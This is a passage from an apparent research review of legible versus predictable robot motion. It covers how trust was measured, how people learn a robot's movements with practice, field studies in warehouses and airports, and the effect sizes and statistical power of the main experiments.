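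People who found their partner's movements more legible gave higher ratings for trust (a correlation of .58), social intelligence (.63), safety (.47) and contribution to the task (.39). Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues take this as evidence that legible movement increases trust. But the researchers did not vary how legibly the partners moved, so trust could instead have made the movements seem more legible. People may find the movements of someone they already like or know easier to read, and the questionnaire had no question about how well the partners knew each other.

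Another explanation, suggested by the interviews, is that a considerate partner who waits could seem legible, safe and trustworthy all at once. Timing was the factor people mentioned most often (72 percent). Many pairs settled into a routine in which one person reached first and the other waited, which prevented collisions without either having to read the other's reach.

Some participants said they couldn't always identify the exact object their partner wanted, but could quickly tell which group of objects it was in. That was enough to help them keep their hands out of the way. People may therefore feel safe with much less information than they need to name the target, the usual task in legibility experiments.

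### Trust in recent robot experiments

Cohen and colleagues varied how the robot Spot signaled its intentions and measured people's trust directly. Spot's body movements made people's predictions more accurate but did not raise their trust. Average trust was about 4.5 out of 7 with no signal and slightly above 5 with text or speech, but the differences were not significant. With 210 participants, the experiment would probably have detected a large effect.

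The wording of the question may explain this result, since it was about how much people would trust the robot to move safely around others. A lean to the left signals that Spot is about to turn left, but gives little indication of whether Spot will notice a child running past. People could have understood the signal perfectly and still had no reason to change their answer. Spot's path was also the same with every signal, so the experiment doesn't directly compare legible and efficient motion.

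The correction experiment could have compared trust in legible and predictable motion. Its participants filled in a questionnaire about trust in automation after supervising the arm, but the paper doesn't report their answers. The most direct comparison is therefore the 2015 tea-order experiment, which had 18 participants.

### Estimating trust from behavior

Questionnaires usually come at the end of a session, when people may have forgotten moments of doubt. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate trust from how people and a robot moved while they worked together. Fourteen people each held a beaker while a robot arm poured the contents of another beaker into it. The researchers told them the beakers contained hazardous chemicals, but they contained coarse salt.

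Each person completed the task 16 times. The robot varied how long it took, how far it stayed from the person's body and how high it lifted the beaker. After each new movement, participants compared it with their favorite so far and said which one better promoted trust. The study then tested whether a computer model could predict these choices from measurements such as how soon the person began to move, where they were looking and how curved the robot's path was.

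The model predicted 84 percent of the choices correctly. This figure may be too high, because the researchers had only 210 real comparisons and created another 630 artificial ones from them. According to the paper, they added the artificial comparisons before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test set probably included many of them.

The person's reaction time and attention to the task contributed most to the predictions. Straighter paths, which the researchers counted as more legible, were not consistently associated with greater trust. Campagna and colleagues suggest that people may have cared more about speed.

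However, this is weak evidence against legible motion, because the study measured legibility by the path's radius of curvature, which is larger for a straighter path. A path that bends away from the wrong cup to reveal the robot's goal would therefore score as less legible than a direct one. The robot also brought its beaker to the same place every time, so its path did not need to show which goal it was heading for.

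Participants' behavior is also hard to interpret. Across the group, people tended to prefer a movement when they paid less attention to the task, which might mean they felt confident. But one participant showed the opposite pattern, so a robot that treated a glance away as a sign of trust would misjudge that person.

### Why ratings can mislead

Ratings may fail to show a real benefit if people are already comfortable. In the 2012 path-crossing study, average anxiety was 1.68 on a scale that started at 1, which left little room for improvement. The hallway discomfort ratings were similarly low, and some of the tea-order ratings were close to the top of the scale.

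People may also be judging robots in general, or the laboratory, more than the motion they have just seen. In interviews after the path-crossing study, 17 of the 18 participants said they believed robots have a built-in safety system that prevents them from hitting anyone, and none was afraid of the robot. Someone with that belief has no reason to feel safer when the robot shows its intentions earlier. The participants were also watching videos, so the robot could not have hit them.

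A halo effect can also make a benefit look larger or broader than it is, because people who enjoy an easier task may rate the robot higher on everything. In the 2014 analysis, ratings of safety, comfort and reliability correlated at .87 to .90, so participants hardly distinguished between them. In the real-arm test of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, intuitiveness and collaboration correlated at .93. The paper concludes that feeling understood by the robot is the main reason people feel they are collaborating well, but the same correlation would appear if people answered both questions based on their overall impression.

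Some scales also measure perceptions of the feature that the researchers changed. Hetherington and colleagues, for example, asked participants about the communication of robots with and without signals. A higher score on such a scale confirms that people noticed the signal, but not that it made them feel safer.

The trust people report in a robot can differ from how they act toward it. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a study in which people reported less trust in a robot after it failed but did not change how they spoke to it.

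### More trust and well-calibrated trust

More trust is helpful only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability. People who trust a robot too little waste effort checking it, and those who trust it too much may let it damage equipment or hurt someone.

Suppose people expect a robot to succeed 60 percent of the time when it moves predictably and 80 percent when it moves legibly. If it actually succeeds 75 percent of the time, legible motion makes their estimate more accurate, moving it from 15 percentage points too low to 5 too high. If it succeeds only 25 percent of the time, the same increase makes their estimate less accurate, moving it from 35 points too high to 55. A trust questionnaire would show higher trust in both cases.

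In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, how well the robot supports appropriate reliance. They argue that designers should aim for trustworthiness. They recommend measuring how well people can anticipate a robot by combining questionnaires with measures of behavior, such as how accurately people predict its actions and how often they intervene.

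The studies of legible motion measured how much people trusted the robot or which movement they preferred, not whether their trust matched its reliability. There is no obvious reason for legible motion to improve that match, since it shows what the robot is trying to do rather than how often it succeeds. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* reports that even explanations and a humanlike appearance don't consistently make trust match reliability.

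The correction experiment was suited to testing whether legible motion improves trust calibration, because it varied both the type of motion and the robot's reliability. If legible motion improved calibration, it should have widened the gap in trust between the reliable and unreliable robots. If it only made the robot seem more capable, trust should have risen for both. The corrections can't show which happened, because people made more unnecessary corrections to the reliable robot, and the researchers had expected trust to have the opposite effect.

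Che and colleagues' crossing experiment comes closer to showing appropriate reliance, though only within a single encounter. When the robot planned its movements around people's reactions, people went first more often if it meant to yield, but not if it meant to go first itself. They also said they trusted it more. However, the experiment was small and did not test whether people would trust a less reliable robot less.

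## Repeated-exposure studies: what changes as people get used to the robot

Most experiments on legible motion last a single session, so they show how people respond to a robot that is new to them. People get better at predicting a robot's movements with practice, but nobody appears to have tested whether legible motion keeps its advantage once people are used to the robot.

### Why the advantage might fade or last

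Someone who has watched a robot reach for hundreds of cups may learn to notice small differences between its direct reaches. Legible motion would then give them little extra information. But direct paths to neighbouring cups start out almost the same, as Dragan and colleagues point out, and experience with the robot doesn't make the paths any less similar.

A simple calculation shows how both arguments could be partly right. Suppose a blue cup and a green cup are each 50 centimetres from the robot's hand and 20 centimetres apart. Let g be the gap between the paths to the two cups at a given moment. Let σ (sigma) be the person's uncertainty about where the hand would be on its way to a particular cup, expressed as a standard deviation. If the hand is exactly on the path to the blue cup, and the person judges only from its current position, the probability for blue is:

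P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−g² ÷ 2σ²))

This reaches 88 percent when the gap is twice σ. The direct paths separate by 4 centimetres for every 10 centimetres of travel. Suppose legible paths separate twice as fast at first, and practice halves σ from 5 to 2.5 centimetres.

| Distance the hand travels before the person is 88 percent sure | Direct paths | Legible paths |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 25 cm | 12.5 cm |
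| Experienced user | 12.5 cm | 6.25 cm |

In this example, practice halves legible motion's advantage. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that newcomers are equally unsure about both kinds of path. If a bowed path puzzles people at first, legible motion could start with a smaller advantage and gain more from practice.

### Learning how a robot moves by watching it

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested how well people learn to predict a robot's path. They recruited 25 people online and showed them videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle at 13 positions on a table, starting with the simplest reaches. They told participants to try to learn how the robot moves.

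Participants took the same test before and after the videos. It had six situations: two from the training videos, two with a different starting pose or an extra obstacle, and two with the bottle in a new position. For each one, participants looked at a picture of the robot and the bottle, imagined the reach and described it. They then watched three clearly different reaches and chose the one they had expected, or chose none. An answer was correct if it was the reach HERB would make.

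Accuracy rose from 62 to 77 percent (p = .0035), compared with 33 percent for picking one of the three videos at random. It was highest for the situations from the training videos, at 84 percent. Accuracy did not improve for the new bottle positions, which were at the edge of the area HERB had demonstrated. Participants were still fairly confident that they could predict the robot's movements, with an average rating of 5.76 out of 7.

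The researchers then made the motion less natural by changing the planner's cost function so that HERB moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of how people reach. With 24 new participants, accuracy rose from 34 to 48 percent (p = .0084). The gain was almost the same as before, 14 percentage points instead of 15, but people started from a much lower level and were still wrong about half the time.

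People learned something from the training, but their old expectations seem to have persisted. When the natural reach was one of the options, 48 percent of answers after training favored it, while 43 percent favored HERB's actual reach, up from 29 percent before training.

Showing people 21 or 29 examples of the unnatural motion instead of 13 did not help. Accuracy was lower with 29, though Dragan and Srinivasa say this drop could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that the first test may have drawn people's attention to the situations in the second. No group took the test twice without watching the training videos, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the videos.

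The study tested predictability, since participants always knew where the bottle was and had to say how the arm would get there. It suggests that watching a robot reduces σ in the calculation above, but it doesn't show how soon people would recognize the goal. A person could learn HERB's direct reach to each of two bottles perfectly and still be unable to tell the two reaches apart in the first few centimetres.

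Better predictions also affected where people stood. In another experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real HERB as they could while feeling confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer on average (p = .0031), and half of them were too close to be safe. Their comfort ratings started near the top of the scale and hardly changed. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

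### Teaching with contrasting examples

Choosing examples more carefully may help more than adding more. *Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) draws on variation theory, an account of classroom learning in which people grasp a concept better when they also see what falls outside it. For instance, a child learning what "red" means needs to see something that isn't red.

The researchers used a robot arm that moved one joint at a time, starting with the wrist. One group watched 14 videos of this motion. Another watched seven pairs of videos. Each pair showed the same reach done wrist first and shoulder first, with the wrist-first video labeled as correct. Everyone then tried to pick out the wrist-first motion from three videos, the other two showing shoulder-first and natural motion.

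| Share of correct answers | Correct examples only | Contrasting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| Situations from the training | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| New situations | 50.0% | 72.4% |

In a third group, which had no training, only 2 percent of answers were correct, and about 90 percent favored the natural motion. In the 2014 study, familiarization still helped when motion became less humanlike, although Horter and colleagues say the study found that it didn't. In their own experiment, familiarization raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

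The extra benefit of contrast is less certain. The difference across all situations was not significant (p = .08), but the difference in new situations was (p = .01). Both p-values match one-sided tests, and the second test seems to have treated each person's two scores as coming from different people. The contrast group also had an advantage in the test because they had already seen the shoulder-first motion labelled as wrong, while the other group had never seen it.

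All three videos in this experiment also ended in the same place, so people had no need to infer the robot's goal. A version about goals could show reaches to two neighbouring cups side by side and point out where they begin to differ. Such a lesson might help people infer the goal of a direct motion sooner, though not before the difference is large enough to see.

### Practice effects in shared tasks

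*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) is the closest existing test of legible motion over repeated encounters. It studied 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. The students screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table, and they didn't know which block it would take. Each student did 12 rounds in about 20 minutes with either predictable or legible motion. The predictable arm went straight to the block, while the legible arm first lined up with the block's column on the table's grid.

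Students paused more in the early rounds and moved simultaneously with the robot more in the later ones. With legible motion, they paused considerably more in the early rounds if the arm was slow than if it was fast. Speed made no such difference with predictable motion. Howell and colleagues suspect that slow legible motion confused people, who stopped to work out what the robot was doing. If so, people may need time to get used to legible motion.

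That explanation needs a larger test, because the researchers also varied how much the robot's workspace overlapped with the person's, which left only five people in each of eight groups. They didn't measure coordination time. Students could keep working on their bolt whichever block the robot took, so they had limited reason to guess its choice early. Legible motion had no significant effect on comfort (p = .57), but sharing more of the workspace made people less comfortable.

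Practice with direct motion may bring only small gains. With Hoang Dinh and colleagues' straight-moving robot, for example, response times fell by 4.5 percent. Those times included people's own hand movements, however, so their guessing may have improved more.

Few experiments continue over several days. In one that did, Edraki, Maurice and Sternad (2023), *Humans Need Augmented Feedback to Physically Track Non-Biological Robot Movements*, people held a robot's handle as it traced an ellipse and tried to follow it while pushing or pulling as little as possible. The robot either slowed down in the curves as a human hand does, kept a constant speed, or slowed down much more than a hand would. The analysis covered 39 people, who each did 240 trials over three consecutive days.

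With the two unnatural speed patterns, 9 of the 14 people who saw a display of their errors learned to use less force, compared with 1 of the 13 without the display. Even after three days, those with the display used no less force than they had with the humanlike pattern before any training. The people without the display were also blindfolded, so not seeing the robot might explain part of the difference.

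These results are about force, so they are little direct evidence about reading a robot's goal. But they show that long practice doesn't guarantee improvement if people can't tell how they are doing. Guessing a robot's goal should be easier to learn in this respect, because each reach ends at an object and shows whether the guess was right.

People's opinions change with practice too. In Gervasi, Mastrogiacomo and Franceschini (2023), *An experimental focus on learning effect and interaction quality in human–robot collaboration*, 42 people assembled a part with a robot arm 12 times, with different settings for its speed, distance and timing. As the session went on, they trusted the robot more and felt safer and less uncomfortable, but they found the experience less pleasant, especially when the robot was slow. The researchers attribute this to fading novelty and perhaps boredom. People who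 use a robot only once may therefore rate it lower for trust and higher for enjoyment than they would after more practice.

People's movements also become more regular. According to *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016), participants reached hesitantly in their first run beside a robot, and by the seventh run a program could predict their reaches better. Some of the hesitation that slows people in a short experiment might disappear within an hour, however the robot moves.

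Researchers can prevent practice from favoring one condition by balancing the order of conditions, as Dragan and colleagues did in their tea-counter study. This makes the average comparison fair but doesn't show whether the difference between the motions grows or shrinks over time. *Legible Shared Autonomy* averaged each person's five real-arm trials with each type of assistance, so its main results can't show this either. In the correction study, people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = .0095), but the study reports no change in the effect of legible motion.

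### Learning the order instead of the motion

When a task repeats, people may learn which goal comes next and stop relying on the robot's motion. One participant in the tea-order experiment noticed that the cups always came in the same order and then guessed almost immediately, even though the robot used functional motion.

In the observer model, knowing the order changes the prior, P(G). Suppose that partway through a reach, a person with no idea which cup is next would be 62 percent sure of the goal with direct motion and 88 percent sure with legible motion. If knowing the order had already made them 90 percent sure before the robot moved, they would instead be 94 and 99 percent sure. Legible motion's advantage would shrink from 26 percentage points to about 5, even though the person had learned nothing about how the robot moves.

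A long experiment with a fixed order of goals could make it look as if people had learned to read direct motion when they had only learned the order. Shuffling the goals within each round isn't enough, because people can work out the last goal by elimination. Researchers need to draw every goal at random, independently of the ones before.

Many real jobs do have a regular order, though, and there legible motion would help mainly when the robot departs from the routine.

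### An experiment that could settle the question

In 2015, Dragan and colleagues suggested that future work examine whether people come to expect legible motion over time. Testing this, and whether legible motion keeps its advantage, would require several sessions, unpredictable goals and a measure of coordination time on every trial. No published study seems to combine all three.

Researchers could use the tea task with two cups close together and run five sessions over two weeks. One group would work only with legible motion and the other only with predictable motion, since people who saw both might use one to interpret the other. The robot's reaches would all take the same time. Researchers would stop the clock when the person started reaching for the right ingredients, so nobody would have to announce a guess. They would count false starts separately.

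If familiarity can replace legibility, the group that sees predictable motion should gradually catch up with the group that sees legible motion. If the gap comes from the ambiguity of direct paths, both groups may improve, but a gap should remain. The gap could also widen if people need time to learn what the robot's detours mean. Researchers would have to test how the gap changes between sessions, because a nonsignificant difference in the last session alone wouldn't show that the gap had closed.

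In an extra session, half of each group could switch to the other motion. Participants who slowed down would probably have learned how their particular robot moved, while those who did as well as before would more likely have improved at the task in general. A few new cup positions would show whether the learning carried over to them. In the 2014 study, it did not carry over to positions at the edge of the table.

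The researchers should also record total task time and how often people look back at the robot. With experience, people might stop checking their early guesses. Legible motion could then reduce total task time more in the fifth session than in the first, even if its advantage in coordination time had shrunk.

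## Field evidence: robots in warehouses and public buildings

People who share a warehouse or public building with mobile robots want to know what the robots will do next. But no published field trial seems to have measured how much a legible planner improves on an efficient one. The closest is a 2014 trial in which encounters were safer when a robot avoided people the way pedestrians avoid each other than when it took an efficient path.

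### What warehouse workers asked for

In *But where are you going*, Marlena Fraune and Ross Knepper combine five studies from Amazon, which is introducing robots that move carts of goods among human workers.

| Method | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 24 workers, half of whom had experience with the robot | Discussed how people get past each other and what robots should do |
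| Observation | One of the authors | Worked a shift moving carts, with no robots present |
| Turn-signal study | 16 people | Followed and approached a robot with signal lights, with and without a cart |
| Exploratory study | 8 workers and 3 managers | Workers walked among three to six active Proteus robots and commented aloud, while managers joined a group discussion |
| Bodystorming | 20 workers and managers | Acted out encounters, playing both the robots and the people |

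Workers most wanted the robots to move consistently, with few jerks, no sudden reversing, straight paths and a steady distance from the walls. In the turn-signal study, they commented on motion twice as often as on safety. They mentioned only the lights more often, and the researchers kept asking about those.

These requests are closer to predictable motion than to legible motion. When participants played robots that met someone head-on, they imitated a car's blinker or waved instead of moving aside early to show which way they would pass. They also suggested that robots always drive off-center in the aisles, which would make the passing side obvious without a swerve. A robot that kept to one side made some people in Shiba and colleagues' pilot anxious, but workers who see the same robots every day could learn that the robots won't suddenly change sides.

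The workers' silence about legible motion doesn't show that it would fail, since they may not have thought of it. When they pass each other, they already settle on a side early, using gaze and context. The author who worked a shift found that the side became clear about 3 metres away in the most cluttered areas and up to 15 metres away in open ones. Workers had little preference for the right and passed wherever there was room, so a robot would need to recognize gaps to signal a sensible side.

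Unlike people in a laboratory hallway, the workers also cared about the robot's destination. One proposed a sign on the robot's back with the number of its drop-off point. Where routes branch, workers who know the destination can tell whether the robot will turn off before it reaches them, and can choose another route. Destination legibility might therefore be more useful in a warehouse than in a single corridor, although motion, unlike a sign, can't show a destination several turns away.

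Some of the requests conflict. Workers wanted robots to behave the same way whether or not someone was in a hurry, but also to give way to whoever had the heaviest load or the poorest view. The focus groups wanted robots to stay 3 to 4.5 metres from people, which is impossible when a robot passes someone in a walkway less than 2 metres wide. Most bodystorming participants were content to walk around the robots at first because they assumed that robots couldn't adapt. They asked for the right of way only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter.

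Fraune and Knepper acknowledge that nobody has tested these recommendations in the field, and that people may dislike what they asked for once they experience it. Workers can also misread a robot's motion. One worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it could probably stop for a person, without knowing whether it could detect people.

### Trials that compared robot behaviors

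*Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot* (Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues, 2014) describes a pedestrian who didn't notice a robot until it was close, then jumped aside. The robot was already steering around him, but he noticed this too late to feel safe.

To prevent such surprises, the researchers programmed a robot to avoid people in the way pedestrians avoid each other. They had 14 people each walk towards the robot nine times in a shopping mall corridor while it held its course, then fitted a model to the paths people took around it. The robot accelerated slowly and couldn't step sideways, so they had to make the model's avoidance 1.5 times as strong and as far-reaching for the robot to take similar paths.

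One study compared its planner with one that looked for the most efficient safe path. In a head-on encounter, the robot using the efficient planner tended to turn later and less, or not at all if the pedestrian had already moved.

Shiomi and colleagues found the human-like planner safer in two-hour trials among ordinary pedestrians. They judged safety mainly by whether the robot disturbed the normal flow of people, for example by making someone move suddenly. They asked about comfort in a separate controlled experiment.

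This finding supports early, visible avoidance outside the laboratory, but the planner was not designed for legibility. It also accounted for the distance people like to keep, so pedestrians may have benefited from the extra room as much as from the earlier information. The robot relied on eight laser scanners to track people from far away, and a robot with only its own sensors might detect them too late to move the same way.

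*Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) tested a robot clerk that passed participants in a shop aisle while they collected products. The study compared several ways of passing, but the robot stepped aside first in all of them, so the comparison can't show how much stepping aside helped.

Another trial added cues to a robot without changing its path. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a delivery-style robot at three places on a university campus for 15.5 hours. A hidden operator drove it up to a puddle and stopped it there, as if it were unsure whether to continue. Passers-by could look through a peephole to read what the problem was and then help.

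Most people walked past without noticing the robot. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed, but it didn't attract significantly more attention. They later added a beep, which drew more glances but didn't significantly increase engagement.

| Place | Cues | Hours | Times people helped | Times per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | Peephole only | 3.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Sidewalk | Flagpole added | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
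| Main path | Flagpole | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Main path | Flagpole and beep | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

The researchers added the cues one after another instead of in random order, so differences between days could have hidden a small effect. Many people who noticed the cues misunderstood them. Two took the waving flagpole for a greeting, and three took the beep for a warning to keep clear.

The robot in this trial was asking for help, not showing its direction of travel, and a parked robot is easier to ignore than an approaching one. But the trial shows that people may not pay attention to a robot they don't expect, whereas participants in laboratory experiments are told that they will meet one.

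### Observations of robots at work

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots in a large European airport for six hours and chose 40 interactions to study closely. The study had no second type of motion for comparison.

In one recording, a robot stopped directly in front of two groups of travelers, who couldn't tell whether it was giving way. As they walked around it, it started moving again, and a mother had to pull her child along to get past. In another, a robot headed for a gap in a café queue. The people in line made room, but it stood turning its steering wheel from side to side and then drove around them.

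A more expressive path might not have prevented either problem. The travelers needed to know why the robot had stopped and whether it was about to start again, but legible planners usually choose a path for a robot that is already moving toward a goal. The people in the queue could see where the robot was heading, but driving through a queue made little sense.

Safety systems can cause similar confusion. Fraune and Knepper explain that an emergency stop overrides the planner's chosen motion. Their warehouse robots sometimes mistook floor reflections for objects, and safety features made the robots slow down or stop unexpectedly. Frequent stops could interrupt a legible path before anyone understood it.

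A robot was cleaning an empty area at an airport gate when passengers began to leave a plane. It got stuck in the crowd until a supervisor drove it away. The cleaning staff prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter. This avoids the problem without changing how the robots move.

Brown and colleagues chose clips that illustrated difficulties, so their study doesn't show how common such difficulties are. They also saw the robots move around without trouble much of the time.

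### How field conditions might change the benefit

| Condition | Typical experiment | Field | Effect on the benefit of legible motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Two or three | Many aisles, doors or tables | Probably smaller with more goals, judging by robot arms |
| Attention | On the robot | On work, phones or companions | No change detected in one hallway experiment |
| People nearby | One | Several, often in groups | Probably smaller, but not tested directly |
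| Occlusion | Clear view | Blind corners and clutter | Probably smaller at blind corners |
| Noise | Quiet | Machinery and crowds | Not tested |
| Production pressure | None | Deadlines | Not tested |
| Training | Little or none | Trained staff or passers-by | Not tested for motion, but training helps with lights |
| Robot speed | Slow | Up to walking speed | Not tested for mobile robots |
| Participants | Mostly students | Workers and the general public | Not tested |

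Curved reaches had no detectable advantage over straight ones when a robot arm could reach for any of 15 cups. There is no equivalent result for mobile robots. Amirian and colleagues tested their restaurant planner in a simulation.

The observer model in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* represents inattention with a number, λ (lambda). The probability of each goal is proportional to exp(−C/λ), where C is the cost of explaining the motion by that goal. In the earlier two-cup example, a λ of 1 gives the right cup a probability of 62 percent on the nearly direct path and 88 percent on the bowed one. For a much less attentive person, with a λ of 4, the probabilities are 53 and 62 percent, so legible motion's advantage falls from 26 percentage points to 9.

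The hallway experiment found no such drop among distracted participants, but they knew the robot was coming. Someone who never notices a robot can't learn anything from its path, though they may still benefit if it leaves them more room.

When a robot poured water for three people, wide movements were not significantly better than direct ones. Large sideways movements also need room. Proteus is 0.8 metres wide, and the walkways in the observation study were 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide. Even right against the wall, the robot would leave only 0.4 to 1 metre for a worker with a cart. Waiting at a wider spot or taking another route would often make more sense than signaling which side it will pass on.

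In Shiba and colleagues' study, people preferred the robot to change lanes early in a straight hallway, but doing so had no clear advantage at a blind corner. Because the same people judged both situations, this is fairly direct evidence that the benefit depends on a clear view. For corners, warehouse workers suggested other solutions, such as a beacon at the end of the aisle or a sound before the robot comes out. Legible motion might be more useful in a loud building, where sounds would be harder to hear but motion would be just as easy to see.

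Production deadlines give workers more reason to act on an early guess about the robot's goal, but they also make the time lost to a robot's detours matter more. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the robot or the worker is holding up the job.

When Fernandez and colleagues piloted their turn signal with 13 people, some thought the light was telling them which side to take, which would have led them into the robot's path. A single demonstration was enough for most people in the main experiment, and it is easier to give one to every warehouse worker than to every airport passenger. Training could either increase or reduce the benefit of legible motion.

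A fast robot would need to signal earlier or slow down near people, as the focus groups wanted. When the slow hallway robot used social momentum, it and undistracted people secured a comfortable clearance when they were a little over 2 metres apart, 1.63 seconds before they would meet. If a robot and a worker each moved at 1.3 metres per second, they would have to secure that clearance from about 4.2 metres away to have the same time left. In the most cluttered parts of a warehouse, even two workers don't settle which side to pass on until they are about 3 metres apart.

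Participants in the two hallway studies were 22 and 24 years old on average, and they rated their familiarity with robotics above the middle of the scale. Older people, children and people who have never seen a robot might respond differently.

### A field trial of legible motion

Goyal and colleagues are preparing to run their system in a university building, where the robot will meet crowds instead of one person at a time. A trial like this could measure the benefit of legibility by switching the same robot between an efficient and a legible planner on randomly chosen days. Both planners would need to leave people the same amount of room, to separate the effect of signaling from the effect of giving way.

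The robot's sensors could record how often people stopped, swerved or stepped back, and how long its trips took. Researchers should count everyone who came near, including people who never looked up, because the average benefit in a real building depends on them too. In a warehouse, they could also count how many carts the workers and robots moved per hour to see whether smoother encounters increased output.

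## Effect sizes, statistical power and replication

Most experiments on legible motion had too few participants to detect a small or moderate benefit reliably. Their nonsignificant results are therefore weak evidence that legible motion makes no difference, and their significant results may overstate how much it helps. Nobody appears to have directly replicated any of the main experiments.

### The main experiments compared

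| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect on behavior | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching videos, 2013 | About 250 online, one video each | Legible and predictable | Guessing score of 6.75 instead of 5.73 | None collected in the guessing task |
| Tea orders, 2015 | 18, within-subjects | Legible and predictable | Coordination time 33% shorter, total task time not significantly different | No significant difference on any scale |
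| Emptying cups, 2018 | 18, within-subjects | Legible and predictable | Marginal effect on time to choose a bin | Higher fluency, contribution and capability |
| Supervising an arm, 2025 | 60 in six groups | Legible and predictable | No significant difference in when people stepped in | Not reported |
| Hallway, 2026 | 45, within-subjects | Social momentum and functional | Clearance secured 1.35 s earlier | Competence 0.70 points higher out of 9, same discomfort |
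| Hallway with distraction, 2026 | 45 others, within-subjects | Social momentum and functional | Clearance secured 1.54 s earlier | No significant difference |
| Steering an arm, 2026 | 15, within-subjects | Legible and efficient assistance | Control effort 27% lower, reaches 12% slower | Intuitiveness 3.17 points higher out of 10 |

These results are on different scales, so comparing them requires a standardized effect size, which is the difference between conditions divided by a measure of variability. Two common measures are how much the benefit varies from person to person and how much people's scores vary within each condition.

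The two methods can give very different effect sizes for the same data. Suppose legible motion saves everyone about one second on a task that takes some people 5 seconds and others 15. The first method gives a large effect size because the saving hardly varies from person to person. The second method gives a small one because people's times differ by much more than one second.

| Measure | Standardized difference | Variability used |
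|---|---|---|
| Reaching videos: guessing score | 0.3 | Between people |
| Tea orders: coordination time | 1.0 | Between people |
| Tea orders: total task time | 0.5 | Between people |
| Emptying cups: time to choose a bin | 0.42 | In the benefit |
| Emptying cups: fluency rating | 0.65 | In the benefit |
| Emptying cups: capability rating | 0.83 | In the benefit |
| Supervising a reliable arm: time of first correction | 0.04 (later) | Between corrections |
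| Supervising an unreliable arm: time of first correction | 0.25 (later) | Between corrections |
| Hallway: conflict-resolution time | 1.2 | Between people |
| Hallway: competence rating | 0.44 | In the benefit |
| Steering an arm: control effort | 0.46 | Between people |
| Steering an arm: time per reach | 0.94 (slower) | Between people |
| Steering an arm: intuitiveness rating | 1.8 | Between people |

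These figures are calculations from the published statistics, and the researchers did not report them. Some are rough because the papers omit information needed for an exact calculation.

The cup-emptying figures are the most straightforward. Chang and colleagues reported an F statistic for each comparison of the two motions, and dividing F by the number of participants, 18, and taking the square root gives the effect size. But they didn't report average times, so it's unclear how many seconds an effect of 0.42 represents.

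Dragan and colleagues showed the average times for the tea orders only in a chart and gave no standard deviations, so the figures of 1.0 and 0.5 come from their p-values. For the hallway, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* gives averages with confidence intervals, but not how much the benefit varied between people. The estimate for conflict-resolution time comes from the width of those intervals, and the estimate for competence uses the residual variation in the paper's statistical model.

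*Legible Shared Autonomy* gives a standard deviation for each type of assistance, but not for the change between them. Its figure of 0.46 for control effort makes the benefit look less consistent than it was. The researchers' test ranked the 15 participants by how much their effort changed. The ranks add up to 120, and participants whose effort rose with legible motion accounted for only 12.

The largest rating effect comes from the smallest study in the table, which used two boxes in almost the same direction. That effect may be accurate for that scene but is a poor guide to effects in other scenes.

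### What 18 or 45 people can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. In a within-subjects comparison of two conditions, it depends on how large the benefit is relative to its variation between people (d) and on the number of people (n). The test statistic is roughly:

t = d × √n

With 18 people, t has to exceed 2.11 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true difference is 0.7, t will be about 2.97 on average and will exceed 2.11 in about 80 percent of experiments. If the true difference is 0.5, t will be about 2.12 on average, and only slightly more than half of experiments will reach significance.

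| True standardized difference | Chance of detecting it with 18 people | With 45 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 80% | Over 99% |

With 45 people, a study that makes a single comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.43. Most of these studies corrected for several comparisons, which lowers that chance.

The tea-order experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate improvement in trust, and the cup-emptying study could just as easily have missed one in the time people took to choose a bin. The estimate of 0.42 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to a large benefit.

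The ratings from distracted people in the hallway are somewhat more informative. If social momentum had improved competence ratings by 0.44, as it did in the first hallway study, the second study would have had about an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. It didn't detect one, which suggests that the effect was smaller but doesn't show that there was none.

Studies that show each person only one type of motion need many more participants, because differences between people obscure the effect. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 20 people supervised a legible robot and 20 a predictable one. Comparing these groups gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. For the reliable robot alone, with 10 people in each group, the difference would have to be at least about 1.3 standard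 deviations.

Low power also inflates significant results. With 18 people, an observed difference must be at least 0.50 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result will overstate it by at least two thirds. This could partly explain the large effects in small studies of legible motion, especially if researchers were less likely to publish studies that found no significant effect.

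### A second look at the tea-order result

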